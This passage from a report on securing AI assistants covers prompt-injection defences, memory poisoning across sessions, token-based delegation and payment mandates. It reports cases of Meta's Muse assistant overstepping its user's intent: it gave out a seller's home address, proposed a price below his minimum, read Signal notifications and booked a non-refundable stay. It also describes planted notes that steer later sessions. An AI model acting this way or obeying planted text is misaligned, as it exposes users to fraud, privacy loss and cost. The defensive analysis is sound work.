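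Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The rule does not depend on wording, so it stops the fraudulent payment however persuasive the hidden text is. Their extension can check such rules against every path through the program before any tool runs, and it has the planner write a new program if any path would break a rule.

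But this rule would also block an honest invoice, since the plumber's real account number arrives by email too. Loosening the rule to accept any account number on an invoice would let the fraudster's through as well. The policy therefore needs either a trusted source for the payee, such as an account number the tenant saved after an earlier job, or the tenant's approval of the new number.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) guards against changes to an action between approval and execution. In its example, an assistant forwards an invoice to an approver, and the assistant's model sees only a summary and a reference number. Trusted software records the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice together, and computes a code from the record with a secret key. The component that sends the invoice recomputes the code and refuses to send it if any of those details have changed. A misled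 model therefore cannot get approval for one recipient and substitute another. It can still propose the wrong recipient from the start, and Ma and Schmid acknowledge that the request will go through if the policy is loose enough to allow it.

### Security paid for in unfinished tasks

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks when another team re-ran it on the AgentDojo benchmark for *AgentSys* (2026). In Ma and Schmid's own tests on the same benchmark, SecureClaw let 0.64% of attacks through and completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% for an undefended assistant.

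Part of CaMeL's loss may come from how the team set it up. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found such descriptions necessary for reasonable performance, and notes that CaMeL's original evaluation also supplied them. A stronger planner might also write better programs. But in the AutoDojo tests, which included newer models, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences and lost the most completed tasks on four of five models.

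CaMeL is harder to apply when the assistant works by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner can set the sequence of steps in advance, but the assistant still has to look at an untrusted page to find out where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such assistants and found that fake cookie banners and altered pixels could still defeat the added checks.

These designs also don't guarantee a truthful answer. If the tenant asks only for a summary of the invoice, a false statement in the invoice can end up in the summary, and there is no payment or other action for the policy to block. Some of the Gemini attacks caused harm this way, by getting the assistant to read out abuse or recommend an investment.

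### When the letter is supposed to give the orders

Suppose the landlord emails a list of things to do before the tenancy starts, and the tenant tells the assistant to work through it. The assistant's actions now have to come from the email, but CaMeL's planner cannot read it and so cannot write the program. Letting the planner read the email would remove the separation that made CaMeL safe.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open, and ran them on AutoDojo. Some requests, such as a change of address, name the action and every detail. Others, such as "pay this bill", name the action but leave the details to a document. The most open requests leave the action itself to the document, as with the landlord's list. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 43.3% of the time on fully specified tasks, 63.9% on those with missing details,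 and 87.5% on the most open. Filters did not remove the difference. When the attacker could rewrite the text, PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on the most open ones. A malicious item on a to-do list need not look like an injection, because the other items are instructions too.

Three designs that restrict the assistant's actions kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task. Two of them did so partly by allowing only reading tools on many of the most open tasks. With only those tools, the tenant's assistant can't make a fraudulent transfer, but it can't pay the deposit either. *AgentDyn* found a similar loss of usefulness on its open-ended jobs, where every defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected model. Meta SecAlign did best, at 53.4%.

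Labels can record that an instruction came from the landlord's email, but the tenant has said that instructions may come from there, so somebody still has to decide how far that permission extends. For example, the landlord's list might reasonably determine which documents to send, but not where to send them.

### Old text in a new session

OpenClaw saves notes in text files and loads them at the start of later sessions. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, point out that these files give the same standing to the user's preferences, the assistant's own summaries and claims from outside. To test a note's influence, they planted a harmless one that called for a short risk review in the assistant's documents. The assistant added the review in 14 of 30 later tasks, although no user had asked for it. It never added the review when the user's instructions contradicted the note.

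The attacks take two sessions. In the first, the assistant does an ordinary job and reads an email or forum post containing a plausible claim, such as a new rule about who should receive copies. It saves the claim in its notes. In the second session, the attacker is absent and the user asks for something harmless, but the assistant follows the note. It may copy the user's mail to an extra recipient while completing the job correctly, so the user has no obvious sign of trouble. In other scenarios, it consults a source the attacker prefers and gives a wrong answer. The attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across four models.

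Checking a message when the assistant reads it does not prevent this, because nothing harmful happens then. Unless the software saves the label along with the note, a stranger's claim later looks like the assistant's own knowledge. Deleting the email would not help, because the effect can outlast the original source, as Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. Good resistance to ordinary injections may not help much either. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites research in which attacks planted in the assistant's workspace succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted single-turn injections.

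ZoneClaw stores outside claims but gives them no authority. It divides the assistant's memory into a fixed policy, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but cannot act on the outside world. Two others plan and carry out the user's tasks without seeing the untrusted zone. A fourth, the gatekeeper, moves a claim into the trusted zone only if it agrees with the policy or with what the trusted zone already contains. An attacker cannot write directly to the policy or the trusted zone.

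Ma and colleagues compared this with four earlier defences. Watcher monitors what the assistant writes to memory, ClawGuard checks actions as the assistant attempts them, and MELON runs the task a second time with the user's request masked. The fourth, from *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) by Darren Cheng and Wen-Kwang Tsao, splits the work between two agents to isolate untrusted content. These are the totals for 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

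| Defence | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97 | 71 |
| Watcher | 82 | 67 |
| ClawGuard | 72 | 66 |
| MELON | 97 | 67 |
| Privilege separation | 60 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 114 |

Much of ZoneClaw's lead in completed tasks comes from its better security, because in half the trials a successful attack made the answer wrong by definition. Across all four models, it let through six of 480 attacks and completed 458 tasks. None of those six attacks involved Sonnet or GPT-5.5.

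This is the best result so far for assistants that keep their memory between sessions, but the record of privilege separation is a reason for caution. None of 649 attacks got past the full system in Cheng and Tsao's own tests, but half of the memory attacks succeeded when Ma and colleagues adapted the defence to their set-up. No other team has yet run a comparable test on ZoneClaw. Its developers tried two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and all 30 trials failed, but with so few trials the attacks' true success rate could still be nearly 10%. The prototype also relies on giving each process its own instructions and tool list, and the operating system does not enforce the separation.

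In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts in each of 30 trials, so it did not simply reject everything new. A true claim is harder to handle when nothing trusted can confirm it. If the plumber really does change banks and emails the new account number, a cautious gatekeeper should leave the number in the untrusted zone until the tenant has checked it, preferably by phoning the plumber.

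## What has the assistant been authorised to do?

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace sales in late September 2026 as an experiment. Muse accepted a low offer for a computer keyboard, sent the buyer Robb's home address and agreed on a pickup that evening. The buyer drove for half an hour while Robb was out, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived.

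The Czech site SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* recounts that the buyer sent a photograph of the entrance, eventually left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

Robb at first said he had permitted none of this, but corrected himself after going through the records with Meta. During set-up, Muse had asked whether it could message Marketplace buyers for him, once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". Muse then used a template containing his pickup address to message "everyone that gave me an offer", as Robb put it in Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. He had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules but, according to Robb, promised to explain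 the scope of the permission more clearly.

Robb had given the assistant a standing permission to send messages. A standing permission stays in force for later tasks until the user withdraws it. But a message to a buyer can disclose an address, commit the seller to a price or say that he is at home, and people who delegate their correspondence don't necessarily mean to delegate all three. Robb could use the button to choose how long the permission would last, but apparently not what the messages could contain.

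Muse also made a mistake unrelated to the button. For another item, it seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press, whose interview with Robb appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). A minimum price can be a written instruction that the model has to keep track of and interpret, or a number that ordinary software compares with each offer. Software can do this reliably only if the assistant has to enter its price in a separate field, because a price in the middle of a conversational message is hard to check.

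Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. We can't tell from this one case how often such mistakes happen, partly because a reviewer with a large audience is more likely than most people to make his mistakes public. But Robb misjudged what he had allowed even though he regularly tests gadgets.

### Notifications from other apps

In November 2026 a Reuters investigation, carried in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d!*, reported a similar gap on a larger scale, drawing on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She was certain she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read push notifications by default on Android phones.

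An app with notification access can read what other apps display in their notifications. Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to show it to its owner. An assistant with notification access can then read it in the notification, even if the user has never connected Signal to the assistant.

Reuters worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce the access. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed the Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps to Muse, and relied on permissions from the initial set-up. The iPhone blocked the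 same requests. The tests showed only what Muse could reach when asked, so the evidence that it did this without being asked comes from the employees' posts.

Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and maintained that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports Meta's reply in more detail. Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request. Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice in the system settings. Meta added that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public. This makes their posts weaker evidence about the public app, but it doesn't explain the results that Signal and AI Now obtained.

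The colleague's "by default" and Meta's "opt in" could both be right if people accept a request during set-up without working out what it covers. Meta's reply fairly describes what the operating system recorded, but the employee's complaint was about something else. She had never connected Signal, so she reasonably assumed that Muse could not read it.

Some of the more alarming posts are poor evidence about permissions. Muse sent one employee two bank balances, although he had never given it any banking information. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, meaning the model made them up, and Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to anyone.

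A columnist accused Muse of reading his Messages chats, which Meta disputes. Apple then sharply restricted developers' use of accessibility tools on Macs and added permissions designed for agents. Google told Reuters that it was considering changes too.

### What the phone inherits from the desktop

Robb pressed a button, and Android users at least pass a system setting, but a Claude Dispatch user may never decide on the phone's permissions. During set-up, the user can switch on Claude's access to files and keep the computer awake. From then on, orders from the phone can use whatever the desktop assistant is already allowed to use. Anthropic presents this as a convenience and points out that it includes things the user can't open on the phone.

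A device inherits authority when it gains a permission because another device already has it. Suppose the tenant connected a work Slack account in spring so that Claude could summarise meetings at the desk, then turned on Dispatch in autumn. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can now have Claude search that account. The tenant approved Slack and the phone for different purposes and never considered what they would allow together.

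A recurring task may also inherit permissions that the user grants after setting it up. Dispatch users can tell Claude once to check their email every morning, and it will keep doing so without another request. Unless the software limits the task to the permissions in place when the user set it up, the morning check could use a connector that the user added months later for something else. Anthropic advises people to understand which files and accounts are accessible before they enable Dispatch. This is good advice, but what Claude can access changes whenever they add a connector.

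Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* calls this gradual growth "authority drift". Kovalsky works for the security company Netskope, which has an interest in the problem, but the three causes he lists are plausible. An agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, a developer links it to one more tool, or somebody grants broad access because that is quicker to configure. Nobody then reviews the agent's total access. In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from the United States and its Five Eyes partners advised organisations to establish what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to check again as its reach changes. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes their guidance to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

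A product could allow the assistant to do less when instructed from the phone than from the desktop. For example, instructions from the phone might let it read files and draft messages, but not delete anything or open the tax folder. This would make Dispatch less useful, since people use it to reach what they left at home. A user who needed the tax folder on a train would either be unable to open it or have to pass a stronger identity check.

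### Why "handle my travel" is not an access rule

An access rule must specify who may do what, to which resource and under which conditions, so that software can definitively allow or refuse a particular action. "Handle my travel" specifies none of this except perhaps a subject area. It leaves unclear whether the assistant may buy tickets or only find them, and whether it may cancel a booking, read the user's passport scan, or give the passport number to a hotel. It also leaves unclear whether the permission covers only this trip or every trip from now on.

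Mistakes about what an assistant is authorised to do can cost money. The Reuters report includes a Meta employee's account of Muse booking a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The report does not include the instructions that led to the booking, but an assistant could easily book a stay when a user who asked for help with a trip only wanted options.

A language model can guess the answers, often sensibly. But if its guess determines what the assistant may do, the model sets the limits of its own authority, and a hostile web page can influence the guess. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, make this argument in guidance for companies. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises their view that a written instruction to a model is not a control, because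 people can get the model to ignore it. They recommend a separate policy engine that checks each tool call and refuses any that no rule expressly allows.

A usable rule for travel might read, "For the Leeds trip on 12 and 13 November, buy train tickets and one hotel night, refundable only, up to £240 in total, with the saved card, before Friday." Software can check a proposed booking against each of these conditions, but most people would not bother to type so much detail.

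Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their framework uses software to translate flexible, natural-language permissions into structured access settings that people can audit. A model may still mistranslate the request, but the user can read and correct the result before the task begins. Ordinary software then applies the settings, and a persuasive web page cannot change them. The settings are rigid, though, so if a strike cancels the train and only a non-refundable coach ticket is left, the assistant has to stop and ask.

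The Leeds rule is a task-specific permission because it ends with the trip. Permission to make refundable bookings of up to £240 for any trip would be a standing permission. Standing permissions reduce the number of approval requests, which matters because frequent requests can lead people to approve them without reading. But the assistant can also use standing permissions for tasks the user did not have in mind, as Robb discovered.

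An assistant should not treat its memory of a past approval as permission to act again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, distinguishes what a system remembers from the authority it still holds. If an assistant booked a hotel in October with the user's approval, its memory of that booking is a useful guide to the user's taste in hotels, but it doesn't authorise a booking in November.

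### Where the limits overlap

Several limits apply to an assistant at the same time, and an action should go ahead only if it falls within all of them. The assistant's effective authority, E, is therefore the intersection of five sets of actions:

E = U ∩ D ∩ T ∩ C ∩ H

U contains everything the user has the right to do. D, the delegated scope, contains what the user has allowed the assistant to do. T contains the actions the current task requires. C contains what the channel allows, and H contains what the host allows. The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to the sets on both sides.

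A permissive setting in one place therefore cannot make up for a restriction in another, and adding a limit can only reduce E or leave it unchanged. Rittenhouse and Johnson insist on U in particular, arguing that an agent should not be able to retrieve a record for people who cannot retrieve it themselves.

The lease example might have these settings:

| Limit | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| User's own rights (U) | The tenant may read, change and delete the files on the desktop, and send mail from one account |
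| Delegated scope (D) | The assistant may read the Documents folder and send mail to saved contacts |
| Current task (T) | Send the signed lease to Dana, once, by 6 p.m. today |
| Channel (C) | Orders from the phone may read and send files, but not delete files or make payments |
| Host (H) | On the desktop, the assistant's software may read the Documents folder and nothing else |

The five limits together allow the assistant only one outward action, which is to email the signed lease to Dana's saved address. It may do this once, before 6 p.m. Software can tie the permission to an exact version of the file with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that a later edit to the lease would invalidate the permission.

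The tenant's tax return is also in the Documents folder. The tenant is allowed to send it to Dana, the delegated scope covers sending it, and neither the phone nor the desktop would block it. Only the task limit stops the assistant from sending it. Without that limit, which seems to be absent once a user has chosen "allow always", the assistant can send Dana the tax return even though the tenant's instruction was about a lease.

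The assistant has to search before anyone can name the file or the address, so it needs a short-lived permission to search the folder and the contacts, and then a separate permission to send what it finds. The details of the permission to send have to come from a trusted source. If a model that has just read a stranger's email chooses the recipient, the stranger may control that choice, and the software will enforce it. The address should come from the saved contacts or from the tenant, for the same reason that CaMeL, described earlier, tracks the source of a payee's account number.

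Even a limit of one use needs care, because the mail provider may accept the lease and then lose the connection before it can confirm. If the software counts the use before sending, it may leave Dana without a lease when sending fails. If it counts the use only after receiving confirmation, it may send the lease twice. A duplicate lease is only untidy, but for a payment the software should count the use first and find out what happened before trying again.

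Two £150 bookings can together exceed a £240 spending limit if the software checks each against the same unspent balance. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe their company ChainIT's payment design, which deals with this by reserving the money before authorising a transaction. Once the first £150 is reserved, only £90 is left for the second booking.

The intersection is also only as narrow as its narrowest limit. For an open task such as "work through the landlord's list", T can exclude very little in advance, so most of the restriction has to come from the delegated scope. As Anthropic describes Dispatch, the channel limit excludes no files or connectors, because the phone may use everything already available at the desk.

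### Tokens that carry a permission

The mail provider cannot see the tenant's conversation with the assistant, so it needs each request to include some evidence of what the tenant has allowed.

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, supplies this evidence without giving the assistant the tenant's password. The assistant's software sends the tenant to the provider's website, where the tenant logs in and sees which kinds of access the assistant is requesting, such as reading mail or sending it. In OAuth, each kind of access is called a scope, which is a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in this discussion. If the tenant agrees, the provider issues an access token with those scopes and usually an expiry time, and checks the token whenever the assistant's software makes a request.

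This is much better than sharing a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, notes that many people still give agents their own credentials. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from its user, and cannot give the agent fewer rights than the user has.

But OAuth scopes are often coarse. Permission to send mail usually covers any mail to anyone, and can't be limited to Dana. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the simple labels with a structured description, which could include a file, a recipient and an amount. If the provider doesn't support those fields, the assistant's gateway can still block mail to anyone but Dana, even though the token it holds permits mail to anyone.

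That leftover power matters if somebody steals the token. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer databases. According to Kovalsky, the tokens carried broad, rarely reviewed access, and the attackers used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Limits in the tokens would have applied to the attackers, but rules inside the sales agent could not have helped because the attackers did not go through it.

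An ordinary token may also leave unclear whether the tenant or the assistant is acting. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging tokens, allows a token to identify both. The assistant's software sends an authorisation server one token for the tenant and another for itself, and the server issues a new token. This token names the tenant as the subject, the person whose rights are in use, and names the assistant as the actor in a separate field. The mail provider can then apply a rule such as "the tenant may delete mail, but an assistant acting for the tenant may not".

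Assistants increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and each handover should pass on no more authority than that part requires. RFC 8693 lets software request a smaller scope in the new token, but leaves it to the server whether to insist on one. Some other token designs build the restriction into the mathematics. In one of them, known as macaroons, the service starts with a secret key k and computes a code for a token with the identifier "id":

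s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly work backwards. To restrict the token, its holder uses the old code as the key for the new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the signed lease")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only to Dana")

The assistant passes on the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. The receiving agent can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It can't remove "only to Dana", because that would require s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The service holds k, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any tampering. The assistant still holds its original, broader token, so this protects the tenant against the receiving agent but not against the assistant.

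South and colleagues combine several of these ideas by adding credentials for agents to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do for the user. A website that receives all three can check who the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed, even if it has not dealt with the agent before.

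Authorisation remains difficult in long chains of agents, such as when one agent starts a second, which then calls a third. NIST treats this case as an open question, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which links agents to one another. Zhu and Cai conclude that these protocols make it easier for systems to work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation.

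### Signed orders to pay

Payments need tighter limits than most emails, and the user may be asleep when it is time to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the live checkout with mandates. A mandate is a digitally signed record that authorises an agent to complete a particular purchase or payment. It has an expiry time and is tied to a cryptographic key, and changing the amount or any other signed detail invalidates the signature.

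A valid mandate can still do harm if it is presented twice. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this replay problem at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. It can happen by accident, for example when an assistant orders a train ticket, the reply is slow, and its software automatically tries again with the same mandate. The signature is genuine and the mandate has not expired, so a merchant that checks only those two things will charge the user twice. An attacker could also copy a mandate from a poorly protected debugging log and present it again.

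The same mandate might also reach the wrong merchant, for example when several merchants use one payment processor. Lan and colleagues found that AP2 did not require verifiers to reject a reused mandate, or to tie a mandate strictly to the intended merchant at the moment of payment. The specification mentioned matching mandates to merchants as a risk, but seemed to leave the check to whoever deployed the system.

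Their fix places a verifier between the agent and the merchant. Before the mandate is signed, software computes a hash of its context:

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the items. The signed mandate includes H. When a request arrives, the verifier recomputes the hash from what it can observe, such as the merchant's actual address, and rejects the request if the result differs from H.

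Each mandate also contains a nonce, a single-use value. The verifier looks up the nonce in a register and records it there as one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both find it unused. The verifier can delete the entry once the mandate has expired, which keeps the register small.

Both checks are necessary. Only the nonce can detect a repeated request to the right merchant, because the context is correct. If a mandate goes to the wrong merchant before anyone has used it, its nonce is still fresh, so only the context hash can detect the mismatch.

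In simulations, the verifier stopped every replay and redirection attack without rejecting legitimate requests, and added about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. The comparison system stopped none, but this contrast is less impressive because Lan and colleagues built that system to check only signatures and expiry, following their reading of the specification. The experiment shows that the extra checks work and add little delay, but because it used a mock merchant and simulated agents, it does not show that real merchants using AP2 have charged anyone twice. Many payment systems already protect against duplicates.

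The verifier also marks the nonce as used before it forwards the request. If the merchant's system then crashes, a legitimate retry looks like a replay, so the assistant needs either a new mandate or a reliable way to find out whether the payment went through.

Blackburn and colleagues describe a similar approach in ChainIT's design. The hash covers the payer, payee, amount, currency, fees and other details, and a single-use credential authorises only that exact transaction. An agent may use an ordinary session credential to log in and propose payments, but the payment system must not accept that credential as authority to pay. The paper describes a vendor's architecture, and independent tests would be needed to establish how well it works.

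### What exists in late 2026

A user can already rely on some of these tools, while others are still proposals:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 | Access by token and scope, without a shared password | Established and in wide use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed limits on a particular request | Published standard, useful only where services support it |
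| Token exchange, RFC 8693 | Separate names for the user and the acting agent | Published standard |
| Transaction Tokens | Authority that stays attached to a request, and narrows, along a chain of services | Draft |
| Login credentials for agents, tied to a user's identity | A way for services to recognise a person's agent | Early work at the FIDO Alliance |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | A checkable link between person, agent and permission | Research proposal |
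| AP2 mandates | Signed authority for a purchase | Public protocol, not yet a settled standard |
| Lan and colleagues' verifier | Single use and a fixed context for each mandate | Prototype tested in simulation |

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AP2, reports that the protocol is moving to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

During 2026 NIST progressed from asking questions to setting out principles, but it has not yet produced tested designs. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how organisations should identify agents and which standards they would need to adapt, and drew more than 600 responses. In September NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These address the sort of theft that exposed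 Drift's customers, but they are guidance for organisations and do not change what a consumer's assistant may do.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, which is the reason for keeping the five limits outside the model. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

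Consumers may have to wait longest for a secure way to connect their assistants. A company can issue identities to its own agents and decide what they may access. NIST's August post acknowledges that an online shop has no such control over the assistants its customers bring. If a customer has shared a password with an assistant, the shop sees the two as alike. NIST advises that the secure way to connect an assistant must also be the easy way, or people will keep sharing passwords.

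The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is working on the same gap. Its community group on AI and identity published a white paper in October 2025. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, the foundation described a mismatch between the fine-grained control that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The foundation's AuthZEN specification defines a common way to check with an outside policy engine whether an action is allowed. An assistant's gateway could use it to check with any compatible engine whether the agent may send a particular file to Dana, but somebody still has to write the policy that the engine applies.

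### A valid token for the wrong Dana

Suppose all of this works, but the tenant knows two people named Dana and the assistant picks the wrong one, the tenant's former dentist. The software issues a token that permits the assistant to send the signed lease to the dentist's address once, before 6 p.m. The token is genuine, it identifies the assistant as the actor, and nobody has altered or replayed it, so the mail provider correctly accepts it and the lease goes to the wrong person.

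A signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain data. Whether the data expressed what the person wanted depends on what happened before the signing. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* applies this point to AP2, whose mandates authenticate the parties and protect the signed details but do not check the text that a merchant supplies. Hidden instructions on a product page could steer the assistant towards a poor choice, and the resulting payment would still carry a valid mandate. Lan and colleagues' verifier would also accept the payment, since the merchant, task and agent would all match.

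An attacker who can influence what the user signs does not need to forge the signature. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a broader security analysis of AP2, lists manipulating a mandate's contents as a separate attacker goal, alongside unauthorised payment and stretching or reusing an authorisation.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has the same limit. After a purchase, it provides proof of what the user authorised. This can help settle a dispute over whether the assistant exceeded its mandate, but it cannot prevent a bad purchase or show that the user misunderstood the terms.

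Robb had given Muse permission to send messages, and it sent them from his account to people who had made him offers. No forged token or stolen password was involved here either. A narrower permission would have helped, such as one that let Muse answer questions about the keyboard but not give out the address until Robb had accepted a particular buyer. But Robb would have had to know in advance that he wanted that distinction, or Muse would have had to offer it.

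## When should the assistant ask first, and does asking work?

If Muse had asked Robb just before it sent out his address, he would have had to judge only one message to one buyer. That is much easier than predicting at set-up what an assistant will do with a permission. But every confirmation interrupts the user, and a user who has to approve each step might as well do the job alone.

Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, acknowledged criticism that dots launched with very conservative settings and constantly asked for permission. He promised to adjust the settings, according to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), and accepted that users need much finer controls. TechCrunch had found that dots would not accept read-only access to cloud storage drives, so users who want a dot to read their files without changing them must rely on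 other rules to prevent changes.

### When each product asks

Dots have built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add Custom Rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains that these determine which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may not take at all. Users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

Stricter limits apply to what OpenAI calls proactive research, background work in which a dot may only read and save private notes. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* notes that neither the dot nor the user's Custom Rules can lift these limits. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice, asked him, and sent it once he approved, so he had to decide only on the step that affected someone else.

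The private notes are a weak point because a dot could record a false claim it reads overnight, and that claim could influence what it proposes in the morning. Users cannot currently view or edit individual memories, so they would have trouble finding the claim there and would have to spot the error in the proposal itself.

Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November for Pro subscribers in the United States, have the strictest confirmation. The user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. A dot can also make purchases with cards saved on merchants' own websites, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. Those purchases still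 need approval, but apparently not this security check.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to eventually stop asking about every purchase and let users approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category and time. Visa likewise told Fortune (2026) that it expects people to approve most agent purchases at first.

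Muse also requires a security check for each purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Robb's experience suggests a looser rule for messages, since Muse seems to have treated one containing his home address like any other.

Anthropic has moved away from asking the user first. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with an automated check instead. The check lets safe actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, Claude tries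 another route or asks the user. On 22 October Anthropic added that most Claude apps would adopt the same default the following week. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, should never pass the check, so the user has to switch modes or run the command personally.

Google's position on Gemini Spark is less clear. After the calendar-invitation attacks, Google listed wider use of confirmations for Gemini, but that list predates Spark and doesn't show which actions Spark treats as sensitive.

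These rules also differ in how they are enforced. The read-only limit on background research restricts the tools themselves, so a persuasive web page can't get the dot to break it. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the model is weaker. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, says a model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a recent revision made controlling side effects a principle that users can explicitly override. A model can misjudge such things, and in a long task it can lose an instruction to ask first. Tom's Guide gives readers sample rules to paste into a dot's instructions and sensibly warns that a privacy instruction does not restrict what the dot can access.

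### Which actions deserve a question

An assistant that asks about everything wears its user out, so it needs some way to sort actions. Four properties matter most: whether the user can undo the action, what it costs, what it discloses, and whether it affects other people. One reasonable set of rules for the tenant's assistant would be:

| Action | Undoing it | Cost | Disclosure | Effect on others | Rule |
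| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the Documents folder | Nothing to undo | None | To the assistant and its provider | None | Go ahead |
| Draft an email to Dana | Delete the draft | None | To the assistant and its provider | None | Go ahead |
| Move a shared appointment | Possible, once someone notices | Usually none | Little | Others may have changed their plans | Ask, unless the tenant gave the new time |
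| Email the signed lease | Practically impossible | None | Signature, address, rent | Dana may act on it | Ask if the assistant picked the file or the recipient |
| Delete old photographs | Easy until the bin empties | None | None | Perhaps the family | Ask before permanent deletion |
| Pay the deposit | Slow and uncertain | High | Bank details | The landlord receives money | Ask every time, with a fresh identity check |

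An action often rates high on one of the four properties and low on another. An email is free to send but practically impossible to take back, so a product that asked for approval only before spending money would have let Muse give out Robb's address.

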